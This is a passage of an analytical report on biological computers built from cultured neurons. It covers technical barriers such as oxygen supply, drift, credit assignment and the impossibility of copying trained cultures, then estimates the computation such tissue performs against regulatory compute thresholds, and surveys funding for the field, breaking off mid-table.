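Learning in fewer steps is most valuable when practice cannot be sped up. A robot that learns by handling real objects has to wait for them to move and fall, and each mistake may damage something. Chong sees drones and robots as promising uses because they operate in the same physical world and at the same pace as people. But robot developers can do much of the training in simulation and copy the result to every robot, while each living controller would have to learn the task from the beginning.

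## Technical barriers to larger biological computers

The obvious way to make a biological computer more capable is to grow a bigger one, since the cultures in these experiments had about a million cells at most and a human brain has 86 billion neurons. Growing more cells is the easier part. Kim and colleagues plated their light-sensitive cultures at 5,000 cells per square millimetre, and at that density a flat culture with as many neurons as a brain would cover about 17 square metres. It is much harder to keep thick tissue alive, to teach the cells anything complicated, and to preserve what they learn.

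### Oxygen in thick tissue

A flat culture keeps every cell close to its nutrients, but a ball of tissue allows much denser connections. An organoid has no blood supply, so oxygen reaches its inner cells only by diffusing in from the surface. If the tissue uses oxygen evenly, the largest radius at which any reaches the centre is

R = √(6DC / q),

where D is the rate at which oxygen diffuses, C its concentration at the surface and q the rate at which the tissue consumes it. Typical values for brain tissue in medium exposed to air are D = 2 × 10⁻⁹ m²/s, C = 0.2 mol/m³ and q = 0.026 mol/m³ per second. They give a radius of about 0.3 millimetres.

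According to *Transforming Brain Organoids Into Functional Platforms*, organoids wider than about 0.5 to 0.7 millimetres start to die at the core. Stanford Bio-X puts the limit at about 3 millimetres, perhaps because an organoid can survive for a while as a living shell around a dead centre. Quadrupling the oxygen in the medium only doubles the radius an organoid can reach. The founders of the field of organoid intelligence want organoids with 10 million cells, a hundred times as many as their own held. At the same density, an organoid half a millimetre wide would have to grow to 2.3 millimetres to hold a hundred times as many cells.

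Blood vessels would solve the problem, but those grown in the laboratory don't yet carry a useful flow. Qian (2026), in *Overcoming diffusion limits to advance brain organoids*, explains that many of these vessels are dead ends with no inlet or outlet, so no pressure drives fluid through them. The vessels are also typically less than 5 micrometres wide. Resistance to flow is inversely proportional to the fourth power of a tube's width, so halving the width makes the resistance 16 times greater. The growth medium used in place of blood also carries far less oxygen.

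A team at the University of California, San Francisco, fused brain organoids with organoids made of blood-vessel cells, and hollow vessels spread evenly through the tissue within weeks. In The Week's *Growing a brain in the lab*, Madeline Lancaster, who first developed brain organoids, calls this a "major step" but says "truly functional" vessels are still a long way off.

The most effective way so far to supply organoids with oxygen and nutrients is to transplant them into a rodent's brain, where the animal's blood vessels grow into them. Such grafts have reached 4 millimetres, but a computer built this way would need live rodents. Other laboratories cut organoids into slices half a millimetre thick and trim them every month, which has kept new neurons forming for at least 150 days. Others pump medium through soft artificial channels, a method that has supplied constructs centimetres across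 in tissues other than brain.

Qian thinks the necessary components already exist and laboratories now need to combine them into a system they can run routinely. That makes oxygen supply mainly an engineering problem, and medical researchers have their own reasons to solve it. The US government has promoted organoids as an alternative to animals in brain research, according to The Transmitter's *Human brain organoids come of age—but still have room to grow* (2026). Connecting several small organoids may also avoid the need for one large one. *Scientists Connected 3 Human Mini-Brains in a Dish* (Starr, 2026) reports that three connected organoids learned something that others could not.

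### Lifespan and drift

In 2025 Talavera and Ulmann put the lifespan of organoids at between 100 days and a little over 15 months, and called extending it one of the field's most important tasks. NIH's *Brain organoid maturation is driven by a lifelike developmental clock* (2026) has since described organoids that a Harvard team kept alive for nearly six years, and that stayed electrically active for at least two years. The team suspects that the fluid it grew them in is why they lived so long.

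A culture can stay alive but become useless as a computer if its responses change. Even when Kim and colleagues used light pulses to steady their cultures, accuracy stayed above 60 percent for only about six hours. After that, the cultures gradually stopped responding to the fastest flashes. Possible causes include synaptic fatigue, changes in the cells' ion channels and damage from overexcitation, but nobody has established which matters most.

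Repeated stimulation also weakens the response. In one of the organoids that Nadimi and colleagues stimulated over a week, the first pulse of the session triggered about 50,000 extra spikes on day 1 and 37,000 on day 7. The average over all ten pulses fell much further, from 32,000 to 8,500. By day 7, the tissue could still respond strongly to the first pulse but could not sustain that response over later pulses, even with 30 seconds between them.

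Lifespan looks like an engineering problem that laboratories are well on the way to solving. Drift is harder because a culture must change to learn. Researchers would have to preserve the useful changes and prevent the rest, and they don't yet know how the cells store either kind.

### Differences between cultures

Cultures differ even when researchers prepare them identically. Kim and colleagues found that 44 percent of their recordings were of the best-performing type. In another 32 percent, the neurons fired in bursts about ten seconds apart, too slowly for a task that presented a new pattern every second. In 17 percent they fired in rigid unison, and in 7 percent they showed little coordination. *The Physical Basis of Prediction* (2025) attributes such variation partly to differences between stem-cell lines and partly to chance in how tissue organises itself.

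The Harvard group had already developed a way to grow organoids with a consistent mix of cell types. However, the same mix of cells can wire itself differently, and *Beyond Silicon* notes that no two organoids have identical connections. Growers can test cultures and discard the bad ones, as chip manufacturers do with faulty chips, so variation makes a good culture more expensive but does not limit how good it can be. Variation is a bigger problem when someone tries to move a skill from one culture to another.

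### Few electrodes, and no known code

Each of the CL1's 60 usable electrodes serves about 13,000 neurons. The densest arrays have more than 20,000 electrodes, according to *From microelectrode arrays to all-optical and multimodal neural interfaces* (Wang, Gordon and colleagues, 2025). With 800,000 neurons, such an array would have one electrode for every 40 neurons.

To estimate how much information gets lost, divide time into milliseconds and let p be the chance of a spike in each one. The spikes can carry at most

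H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits per millisecond. A neuron that spikes once a second could convey about 11 bits per second, and an electrode that detects ten spikes a second could pass on about 81. The first three rows of the table use these figures and assume that every neuron and electrode is independent, so they are upper limits. The last two rows show how much information two experiments actually gave their cultures.

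| | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Spikes of 800,000 neurons | 9,000,000 |
| Recording with 20,000 electrodes | 1,600,000 |
| Recording with 60 electrodes | 4,900 |
| Kim and colleagues' ten flash patterns, one per second | 3.3 |
| The food-seeking agent's odour sensor | 0.13 to 0.26 |

Sixty electrodes could record less than a thousandth of what the neurons might produce. But the food-seeking experiment supplied less than a ten-thousandth of what 60 electrodes could carry, so a shortage of electrodes does not currently limit such experiments. Zhou and colleagues write that methods for reading activity have advanced substantially, but that putting meaningful information into a culture remains "profoundly difficult".

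Part of the difficulty of sending signals to the cells is physical. Current spreads from an electrode and activates many nearby cells. Light can target cells to within 10 micrometres if researchers first make them light-sensitive, but scattering and light damage limit how many cells they can control at once. Building better arrays and optics is an engineering problem. Nobody knows what code the signals should use, though, and finding one is a scientific problem that more electrodes alone will not solve.

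### Missing structure, missing senses and slow signals

At birth, a brain has specialised regions and long connections between them. According to Qian, most organoid methods reproduce only development before the late second trimester. The Transmitter's *Polarized cortical organoids mimic brain’s regional layout* (2026) describes organoids whose gene activity varies from front to back as it does in a second-trimester brain. Other groups have combined several brain regions in one organoid, and its activity became more synchronised over time, but the regions were not fully connected, according to The Medicine Maker's *growing a whole brain organoid*.

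Synchronised activity can be a sign of missing structure. When Nadimi and colleagues stimulated their organoids, nearly all the responding electrodes detected a burst at the same moment, and the researchers could not measure it spreading from one place to another. When thousands of electrodes all record the same burst, they provide little more information than a single electrode would.

The Harvard organoids developed molecular features that normally appear after birth, but they took as long as a human brain would. When the team moved older neurons into younger organoids, the cells kept to their original schedule. If an internal clock sets the pace, growers may have to wait years for mature tissue.

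A child's brain also develops through years of seeing, hearing and moving, whereas a culture receives only a few patterns of electrical pulses. *The Physical Basis of Prediction* proposes giving organoids a curriculum generated by a large language model, but warns that the narrow electrode connection may limit what they can learn from it. Researchers don't know how much structure and experience a useful system would need.

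Neurons will always signal slowly. Because a spike lasts about a millisecond, even a fast neuron fires only hundreds of times a second, while a processor's clock ticks billions of times. The brain compensates by using vast numbers of neurons at once. Slow signals therefore limit a living system's learning speed more than its eventual abilities.

### Which connection should change?

When a culture makes a mistake, hundreds of millions of synapses may have contributed to it. The credit-assignment problem is working out which of them to strengthen and which to weaken so that the culture improves.

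Artificial networks solve it with backpropagation. Take a network with just two connections in a row and an output of y = w₂w₁x. If x is 1, w₁ is 0.5 and w₂ is 2, the output is 1. Suppose the right answer is 2 and the error is E = ½(y − 2)². Backpropagation calculates how the error depends on each weight:

∂E/∂w₂ = (y − 2) × w₁x = −0.5

∂E/∂w₁ = (y − 2) × w₂x = −2

Both results are negative, so increasing either weight would reduce the error, and a small change to w₁ would have four times the effect of the same change to the other weight. The same procedure gives an exact answer for every weight in a network with billions of them.

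The result for w₁ depends on w₂, a connection further along the path. A computer can look up w₂ in memory, but a living synapse has no known access to the strength of synapses beyond its own neuron. *Energy-Efficient Deep Learning Without Backpropagation* (2025) notes that backpropagation also needs a separate backward phase and feedback connections that match the forward ones. Both are hard to reconcile with what neuroscientists know about the cortex.

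Experimenters instead give the whole culture a single signal of success or failure. If every connection varies at random and only the overall score is visible, the effect of each connection is hard to separate from the effects of all the others. The number of trials needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of connections. A culture of 800,000 neurons with 1,000 connections each has 800 million connections. At six seconds per trial, one trial for each connection would take about 150 years.

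Brains clearly do better than that, so a better method must exist. The pole-balancing study came closest to assigning credit from outside, using software that learned which pair of neurons to stimulate after a bad run. The software chose from at most 12 training neurons, which make 66 possible pairs, whereas a culture of 800,000 neurons has about 320 billion pairs.

Computer scientists have also invented learning rules that need no backward pass. The Forward-Forward method trains each layer of an artificial network separately to respond strongly to real data and weakly to corrupted data. But *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) cautions that many brain-inspired methods are not necessarily competitive with backpropagation on digital hardware. Experimenters also can't simply give living tissue a better rule, because its cells already follow their own. *The Physical Basis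 of Prediction* calls working out an organoid's learning algorithms "a formidable open problem". Until someone solves it, engineers can train the software around the tissue, as in reservoir computing, but have no general way to train the tissue itself.

### Mortal computation

Even if researchers found a way to teach a culture a difficult skill, they would have no way to copy the trained culture. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton (2023) uses the term "mortal computation" for systems like this, in which the learned knowledge is lost when the hardware dies.

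Digital computers avoid this by keeping software separate from hardware. Chips are made precisely enough, and run at high enough power, that the same weights produce essentially the same behaviour on any suitable machine. Hinton calls such a model immortal because it can outlast every machine that runs it. A mortal computer gives up this separation to use the quirks of its own hardware, which could save a great deal of energy, but what it learns works only on that hardware.

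*A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* applies this idea of mortality to analogue chips, since small manufacturing differences tie each trained network to its own device. A digital neuromorphic chip such as Loihi 2 avoids this problem because it stores its weights as numbers. A neural culture is an extreme case of the problem. To copy one, an experimenter would have to measure the strength of every synapse, grow a second culture with the same wiring, and set each synapse to match. No laboratory can do any of these steps for a whole culture.

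#### What copying does for training

Copying lets developers divide the work of learning. They load the same weights onto many machines, give each machine different data, and average the changes:

w_new = w + (Δw₁ + Δw₂ + … + Δw_M) / M,

where M is the number of machines. If a weight starts at 0.50 and two machines want to raise it by 0.04 and 0.02, both continue with 0.53. Each machine now benefits from data that only the other one saw. With a thousand machines, a model can gain a thousand hours of experience in one hour. Hinton credits this kind of sharing with letting chatbots learn thousands of times more than any one person.

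Averaging weights across copies of a model works because each weight plays the same role in every copy. Two cultures have no matching synapses, so they cannot be averaged this way. If a thousand cultures each trained for an hour, each would still have only an hour's experience.

An operator with a thousand cultures also has to train each one, and then train their replacements when they die. Thomas Hartung estimates that a capible biocomputer might need several years of training, but a CL1 can keep its cells alive for only six months. Even if an organoid lived for six years, three years of training would take up half its life. Its owner could not save its state before a risky experiment and restore it afterwards, which would also complicate safety testing.

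Hinton describes one way to pass on knowledge, in which a younger machine imitates the outputs of an older one. People teach one another in much the same way, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process". Imitation conveys only what shows up in behaviour. For the food-seeking cultures, that behaviour was a choice among three moves, which can carry at most about 1.6 bits.

#### How strong the argument is

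Some researchers regard mortality as an advantage. *Mortal Computation* (2023) makes it the foundation of a formal framework for lifelike intelligence, in which a system's body and computation are inseparable. Talavera and Ulmann cite proposals that mortal computers could lead to artificial general intelligence. The expected benefits are efficiency and adaptability, though current biological computers have not yet proved efficient.

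The best objection to Hinton's argument is that every person is a mortal computer. Mortality evidently does not prevent a single system from becoming highly capable if it has a brain's structure and about 20 years to learn. But it does rule out the strategy behind today's most capable AI, which is to train one system on far more material than any individual could absorb and then run copies of it everywhere. A company with mortal computers would have to train each new one from the start, as a school does with each new intake.

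### What researchers have moved between cultures

Two projects published in 2026 did carry something from one culture to another. Neither of them moved anything that the cells had learned.

Zhou and colleagues transferred stimulation settings from one group of cultures to another. The best settings from the first group also produced learning in the second. They worked across somewhat different tissue, since the first group contained cells from both the cortex and the hippocampus and the second contained only cortical cells. The 12 successful combinations of settings were very similar. All used a minimum of 4 pulses per second and a current of 2.5 microamps, for example, and they differed mainly in the maximum pulse rate and the length of each pulse. But each combination consists of six numbers that describe how to stimulate a culture, and each new culture still had to learn the task from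 scratch.

The "knowledge transplant" of Kim and colleagues transferred only the trained readout. It works in four steps:

1. The researchers train a readout on an "expert" culture, using thousands of flash patterns.
2. They show a small number of the same patterns to a "student" culture with similar spontaneous activity.
3. They calculate a transformation that lines up the student's responses with the expert's.
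4. They use it to convert the expert's readout into one that suits the student, and then refine the result with further training.

Suppose one pattern produces eight spikes at electrode A and two at B in the expert, but two at A and eight at B in the student. The transformation swaps the electrodes, and the expert's readout works again. In the experiment, the transformation had to align 128 channels. Within about ten minutes, student cultures with a transplanted readout outperformed the best result the same cultures achieved with a readout trained from scratch. After an hour, they were about 20 percent ahead.

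Kim and colleagues hope that such transplants will allow knowledge to accumulate across generations of cultures. But a transplant transfers only the trained readout, not the expert culture's synapses, and it works because the readout is linear and the two cultures already behave alike. The method would not work for a skill stored in the cells, as in the food-seeking task, because there would be no trained readout to transplant. Schottlender and colleagues still list transfer between living systems among the field's open questions.

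### Which barriers matter most

The human brain suggests how to rank these barriers. People are highly capable even though their brains have slow signals, differ from one another and cannot be copied, so these limits seem less serious. Credit assignment, blood supply and large-scale structure seem more serious, because laboratories have not yet solved these problems as evolution has.

Credit assignment is the most serious barrier, because even a large, healthy culture with perfect electrodes would be of little use if nobody could teach it. The second is the difficulty of copying what a culture has learned. This matters less for a single system than the brain's example might suggest, but missing structure makes it worse. Tissue without a brain's inherited organisation would probably need more experience than a person does, and cultures cannot pool what they learn.

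| Rank | Barrier | Kind of problem | Likely effect of solving it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credit assignment | Scientific | Existing cultures could learn harder tasks |
| 2 | Copying | Scientific, possibly permanent | Cultures could share the little they learn |
| 3 | Missing structure and senses | Scientific | Tissue would need less training |
| 4 | Drift | Partly scientific | Skills could build up over weeks |
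| 5 | Interface | Engineering, apart from the code | Tasks could have richer inputs |
| 6 | Oxygen supply | Engineering | Organoids would be larger but no easier to teach |
| 7 | Slow signalling | Permanent | Training would be faster |
| 8 | Differences between cultures | Mostly engineering | Growers would discard fewer cultures |
| 9 | Lifespan | Engineering, well advanced | Operators would replace cultures less often |

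The order in the middle of the table is debatable, since a richer interface might help researchers work out how to teach the cells. But much of the clearest recent progress, including organoids kept alive for six years and hollow blood vessels, has been on barriers in the lower half. A larger or longer-lived organoid is therefore weak evidence that a capable biological computer is near. A culture that learned a task with hundreds of independent inputs, kept the skill for weeks and passed it to another culture would be much stronger evidence.

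## How much computation a piece of living tissue performs

If researchers did overcome those barriers, a law that counts training computation would need a figure for how much computation the tissue had performed. Engineers can count a processor's operations because it multiplies and adds numbers in discrete steps. In a neuron, charged particles flow through channels, voltages rise and fall, and chemicals drift across the gaps between cells, but none of these events is an arithmetic operation. Anyone who wants a FLOP count must therefore decide which events matter and how many arithmetic operations to count for each.

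Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compares asking how much computation a brain performs to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. That question has no clear answer, but a builder can work out how many bricks would be enough for a bridge that does the same job. Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, therefore asks how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), which uses one brain as a unit of computing capacity, also concedes that the amount of computation a brain does "has no canonical answer".

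### Three ways to assign a number

The most common method counts synaptic events, the arrivals of spikes at synapses:

C = S × r × k,

where S is the number of synapses, r the average number of spikes reaching each one per second, and k the number of FLOP allowed for each spike. Carlsmith's figures for a human brain are:

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses (S) | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per synapse per second (r) | 0.1 | 1 |
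| FLOP per spike (k) | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s (C) | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

One FLOP per spike is enough if the only effect that matters is a fixed rise or fall in the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one addition. The allowance of 100 FLOPs per spike leaves room for effects that change over time and for things nobody has discovered yet. The firing rates are low because spikes use energy. By one estimate Carlsmith cites, an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

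Later estimates differ mainly in these inputs. *More than MACs* (2025) uses a firing rate of 0.7 spikes per second, which gives 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) estimates 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, but it assumes that every neuron fires at its physical maximum of 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second, about a thousand times the average rate of real neurons.

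A second method asks what it would cost to simulate each neuron. Simulations usually update every neuron at each tick of a clock, whether or not it spikes, so the cost depends on how detailed the model is and how fast the clock runs. Carlsmith compares several models, including these:

- A simple spiking model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich takes 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or about 10¹⁵ for a brain.
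- The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through the cell's membrane, takes 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron, or about 10¹⁷ for a brain.
- An artificial network that predicts the output of a very detailed model of one cortical neuron takes 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, or about 2 × 10²¹ for a brain.

Carlsmith takes the last result as a sign of possible hidden complexity but not as strong evidence, partly because the team that built the network thought a smaller one might be enough. The computation needed to predict a system is also different from the computation that people can use the system to do. Carlsmith's example is a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to forecast but cannot do the supercomputer's other work.

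Simulating a brain in more detail can increase the computation required almost without limit. According to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a 2008 study of brain emulation gave 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP/s for the three levels of detail that workshop participants found most plausible. The last figure is probably far more than the brain could compute. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, and an estimate in Carlsmith's report suggests that this limits a brain running on 20 watts to about 10²² bit erasures per second. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) still lists as unresolved which biological details a faithful copy needs.

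The third method compares the brain with software that does similar tasks. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that software needs about 10⁹ calculations per second to do what the retina does, and scaled this up to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. Eric Drexler compared several AI programs with the parts of the brain that do similar work and concluded that a brain's basic functions need less than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. These estimates measure useful work more directly than the others, but they depend on the rest of the brain resembling the parts that software has imitated.

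Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He warns that the experts who agreed to talk may have leaned towards low figures. Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, argues for 10²¹ and thinks even that is too low. *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near*, a reply to Dettmers, treats the amount of computation that brain-like algorithms need as an open question. The range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ is a reasonable working assumption, but the true figure could lie outside it.

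### A culture running for six months

A CL1 holds about 800,000 neurons and can keep them alive for six months, or 15.8 million seconds. If 86 billion neurons perform 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, each one accounts for about 11,600. The culture's lifetime total is then

800,000 × 11,600 × 15.8 million ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

This assumes that a neuron in a dish has as many connections as one in a brain and is just as active. Counting events directly gives nearly the same total, 1.3 × 10¹⁷, assuming 1,000 connections per neuron, one spike per second and 10 FLOP per event.

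It would take about 68 million such cultures to reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Carlsmith mentions a graphics processor, the V100, that cost about $10,000 in 2020 and performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At full speed, it would do as much computation in 25 minutes as the culture does in its entire six months.

The table carries the uncertainty through this example and through a second one, a human brain running for thirty years:

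| FLOP/s assumed for a whole brain | One culture, six months (FLOP) | Cultures needed for 10²⁵ FLOP | One brain, thirty years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (low end) | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 6.8 billion | 9.5 × 10²¹ |
| 10¹⁵ (central) | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 68 million | 9.5 × 10²³ |
| 10¹⁷ (high end) | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ | 680,000 | 9.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²¹ (Dettmers) | 1.5 × 10²³ | 68 | 9.5 × 10²⁹ |

Present devices perform negligible computation at any estimate in Carlsmith's range. Even at the high end, an operator would need 680,000 machines, which would cost about $24 billion in total at list price.

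Using the estimate in the bottom row, the 67 CL1 units from which Zhou and colleagues took power readings would together perform almost 10²⁵ FLOP in six months. Yet even the team's best cultures only partly learned the simple food-seeking task. Even if 10²¹ is the right figure for fully simulating a brain's neurons, it is a poor guide to what neurons in a dish can do.

The same task shows that the lower figures also have this weakness. The cultures took 23 to 38 minutes to play 150 moves, and at the central estimate they would have performed 1.3 to 2.1 × 10¹³ FLOP in that time. The artificial network that learned the same task had eight hidden units. If it took in one sensor reading and scored three moves, a training step on one example would take a few hundred FLOP. If it also trained on 100 stored examples after every move, it would still have used only about 10⁷ FLOP over the 600 moves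 it needed to match the cultures. Counting events therefore gives the cultures roughly a million times as much computation as comparing performance does, because a FLOP count based on spikes includes all of a culture's activity, most of which contributes nothing to the task.

### A brain running for thirty years

Thirty years is about 950 million seconds, so a brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs roughly 10²⁴ FLOP by the age of 30. That is a tenth of the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, yet a person of 30 can do science, run a company or plan a crime. A brain-like machine that learned as efficiently as a person could therefore become highly capable and stay below the threshold, even if a regulator counted every synaptic event.

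This conclusion is less secure than the one about cultures. It fails if a brain performs more than about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, a value that is well inside Carlsmith's range and that *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* adopts. At Carlsmith's high end, a thirty-year-old brain would have performed nearly ten times the threshold amount of computation. Carlsmith thinks the reasons for lower figures are somewhat stronger than those for higher ones, so the conclusion probably holds, but not by a wide margin.

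Another major reason the total is low is that neurons are slow. At the central estimate, a single brain-sized system would need 317 years to reach the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which is longer than anyone could keep it running. It would stay under the threshold whether or not it learned anything, so the argument depends on whether such a system could learn as a person does.

#### The lifetime anchor

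Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the same calculation for a different purpose in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra wanted to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the world economy. One of six starting points, the "lifetime anchor", was the computation a human brain performs while growing up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 32 years, this also came to about 10²⁴ FLOP.

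Cotra doubted that developers could train such an AI so cheaply, and gave several reasons:

- AI models needed far more data than people. The language model GPT-3 had trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading, and a program that played the strategy game StarCraft II had practised for 10,000 lifetimes.
- Babies may be born with an intuitive grasp of faces, language and physical objects, which software has to learn or engineers have to build in.
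- If 10²⁴ FLOP were enough, some company could already have afforded it and would probably have done it.

Cotra therefore raised the estimate a thousandfold, to 10²⁷, and then to about 10²⁸ after ruling out amounts companies had already tried. Even then, Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only about a 5 percent chance of being the right guide.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) found that Cotra was right to expect progress to come from more computation, but put the arrival of human-level AI too late. The main error was assuming that the efficiency of training software would improve 1.3-fold a year, when it improved about threefold. At a threefold gain each year, a result that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in about two years. Conventional AI can therefore also become capable below a fixed compute threshold, without using living tissue.

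### Would tissue learn as a person does?

Cotra's thousandfold increase does not apply directly to living systems, because much of it reflects inefficiency in training software that neurons might avoid. But a person's ability to learn depends on more than neurons, and a machine built from cultured tissue would lack much of what makes a human upbringing so efficient.

Some of the computation behind a person's abilities comes from evolution. Cotra estimated the computation in all the nervous systems that have ever lived by multiplying about 10¹⁶ seconds of animal history by 10²⁵ FLOP/s across all the animals alive at a time. The total is 10⁴¹ FLOP, which is 10¹⁷ times the lifetime figure of 10²⁴ FLOP. If people learn quickly because of that evolutionary search, then the lifetime figure leaves out nearly all the computation that made their learning possible.

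A builder of biological computers would not have to repeat evolution's computation, because every human stem cell already contains its results in the genome, which holds about 750 megabytes of information. A regulator would also have little reason to count that computation, just as nobody adds the brainwork of human writers to the training computation of a language model, so it is a weak reason to raise the FLOP count. But a genome only helps if the tissue grows into the structures it describes, and organoids so far follow early development only in part. This is a strong reason to doubt that a dish of human neurons will learn like a human.

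Copying makes a bigger difference to the comparison. The 10²⁴ FLOP of a human upbringing produces one brain that nobody can copy, so a builder who wanted a million trained brains would have to repeat the upbringing a million times, for a total of about 10³⁰ FLOP. A digital model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train can be copied a million times without any more training computation. A single model can also serve many people at once. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) gives the example of one model on one cluster of processors that provides conversations for a hundred virtual friends.

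Part of the danger of a capable model is that thousands of copies can work at once. A single living system would lack this advantage, which weakens the safety worry but does not remove it. If the system learned only as much as a person, it would add one capable mind to a world that already has billions. It would pose the same kind of risk as a widely copied model only if it exceeded human abilities or if many such systems worked together.

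Finally, a brain does not learn alone. Carlsmith notes that many tasks require a body or depend on information processing outside the brain, and that findings from neurons in a dish may not hold in a living animal. Even a very long-lived culture would have little experience to learn from. At the food-seeking cultures' maximum of about 0.26 bits per second, it would receive about 31 megabytes of input in thirty years, roughly the data in a few high-quality photographs.

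## Funding, and forecasts of when biological computing could matter

The argument's second premise is that somebody could build biological computers at a useful scale. Doing so takes money, but known funding for the field is small, and more than half of it comes from the US government.

The largest sum is the $36 million that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is offering for five to seven awards in its call for proposals, *Organoid Cytomorphic Intelligence Resulting from Convergent Understanding and Information Transfer (O-Circuit)* (2026). The US National Science Foundation (NSF) put $14 million into seven organoid intelligence projects in 2024 and made more grants of about $2 million each in 2025. Boise State University's *Researchers awarded $2 million grant to advance organoid intelligence research* (2025) describes one of the 2025 grants, for a ball of living cells wrapped in a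 ribbon of electrodes. NSF's *EFRI BEGIN OI* award record for Lehigh University covers another, on computing with cortical organoids. The programme also funds computing with bacteria, which have no neurons, according to NSF's *EFRI BEGIN OI* record for Rice University. The call for proposals behind these grants is now marked "archived", so further money would probably need a new call.

Cortical Labs raised $10 million in 2023. Startup Daily's *The biotech startup behind the petri dish of brain cells* lists In-Q-Tel, a venture fund backed by the CIA, among the investors, and Business News Australia reported that investors offered more than the company was seeking. The company raised a second round in March 2026 but did not disclose the amount. Gobi Partners (2026), a venture firm, joined that round through a fund backed by Khazanah Nasional, Malaysia's sovereign wealth fund. Cortical Labs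 has set up its manufacturing in Malaysia. Australia's contribution was a grant of 245,000 Australian dollars to help turn the prototype into a product, according to DataCentreNews UK's *Cortical Labs CL1 commercial milestone after AUD $245k grant* (2026).

| Date | Recipient | Funder | Amount (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Cortical Labs | Horizons Ventures, In-Q-Tel and others | 10 million |
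| 2024 | Seven research projects | NSF | 14 million |
| 2025 | Boise State University | NSF | 2 million |
| 2025 | Lehigh University | NSF | 2 million |
| February 2026 | The Biological Computing Company | Primary and others | 25 million |
| March 2026 | Cortical Labs | Horizons Ventures, 3C, Gobi Partners and others | Undisclosed |
| March 2026 | Singapore data centre | DayOne | Undisclosed |
| Reported April 2026 | Cortical Labs | Australian government | Under 0.2 million |
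| May 2026 | Five to seven teams | DARPA | 36 million (planned) |
| – | FinalSpark | – | Unknown |

The known amounts add up to about $89 million, of which $54 million is US federal money. The true total is higher, because the table has no figures for three rows and leaves out smaller grants, including those in other countries. But DARPA's $36 million is a budget for the next few years, and The Biological Computing Company's first product is software that runs on ordinary chips.

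Conventional AI attracts far more money. Runway, a start-up whose AI simulates worlds, raised $315 million in one round (Garfinkle, *Two neurosurgeons just raised $25 million*, Fortune, 2026), three and a half times the known total of $89 million for biological computing. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, much of it on AI data centres, which means they would spend roughly $89 million every hour (*Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, Fortune, 2026).

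A field with a small budget can still grow. Research on artificial neural networks was a minor speciality in 2010, and funding rose sharply once researchers saw that larger networks, trained in the same way on more data, kept improving. Investors in living neurons have no such trend to rely on. The closest evidence is the report that three connected organoids learned something that others could not.

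### The Melbourne and Singapore installations

Cortical Labs opened a "Bio Data Centre" in Melbourne in March 2026. It holds 120 CL1 units, which the company had been assembling since September 2025, according to Information Age's *This Melbourne data centre runs on human brain cells*. The units run the company's cloud service, which people around the world are using to test possible applications, according to DataCentreNews UK. The hardware is worth $4.2 million at list price, but Cortical Labs built it for its own service, so the centre shows that the company expects customers. Neither report gives the number of paying users or the hours they rent.

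The Singapore prototype is smaller, a single rack of 20 units. NUS Medicine grows the cells, and the partners showed the rack to about 80 guests on 6 August 2026. DayOne, a data-centre operator, is providing capital, and the partners are exploring a phased expansion to as many as 1,000 units if the technology is proven and regulators approve. A thousand units would cost $35 million at list price, and DayOne has not committed to buying them. The partners will first use the prototype to measure performance and efficiency, and they are still finding out what the machines are good for. Hon Weng Chong, the chief executive of Cortical Labs, said at the August event that the aim is "to uncover the use cases where that advantage matters most".

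DayOne may also have a reason to invest even if the neurons never do useful computing. Singapore is making at least 200 megawatts of new data-centre capacity available under tighter energy rules, and the company's announcement presents the project as support for the government's plan for greener data centres. A visible low-energy project could help an operator that wants to expand there.

Medical research is a more solid source of demand. Gobi Partners says researchers can use a CL1 to see how networks of living neurons respond to drugs for the nervous system. Drug companies need human neurons for this work, even if the neurons compute badly. Sales could therefore grow a great deal without any progress in AI, so they are a poor measure of capability. However, they would pay for factories, trained staff and reliable supplies that a later AI project could use.

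### O-Circuit, a public test with a timetable

DARPA's programme offers better evidence about the next few years, because the agency has published numerical targets. One group of teams will try to teach living neurons a version of Ms. Pac-Man. Another will connect neurons to biological smell sensors and use them to guide a drone to the source of a chemical.

| Target | Phase 1 (18 months) | Phase 2 (14 months) |
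|---|---|---|
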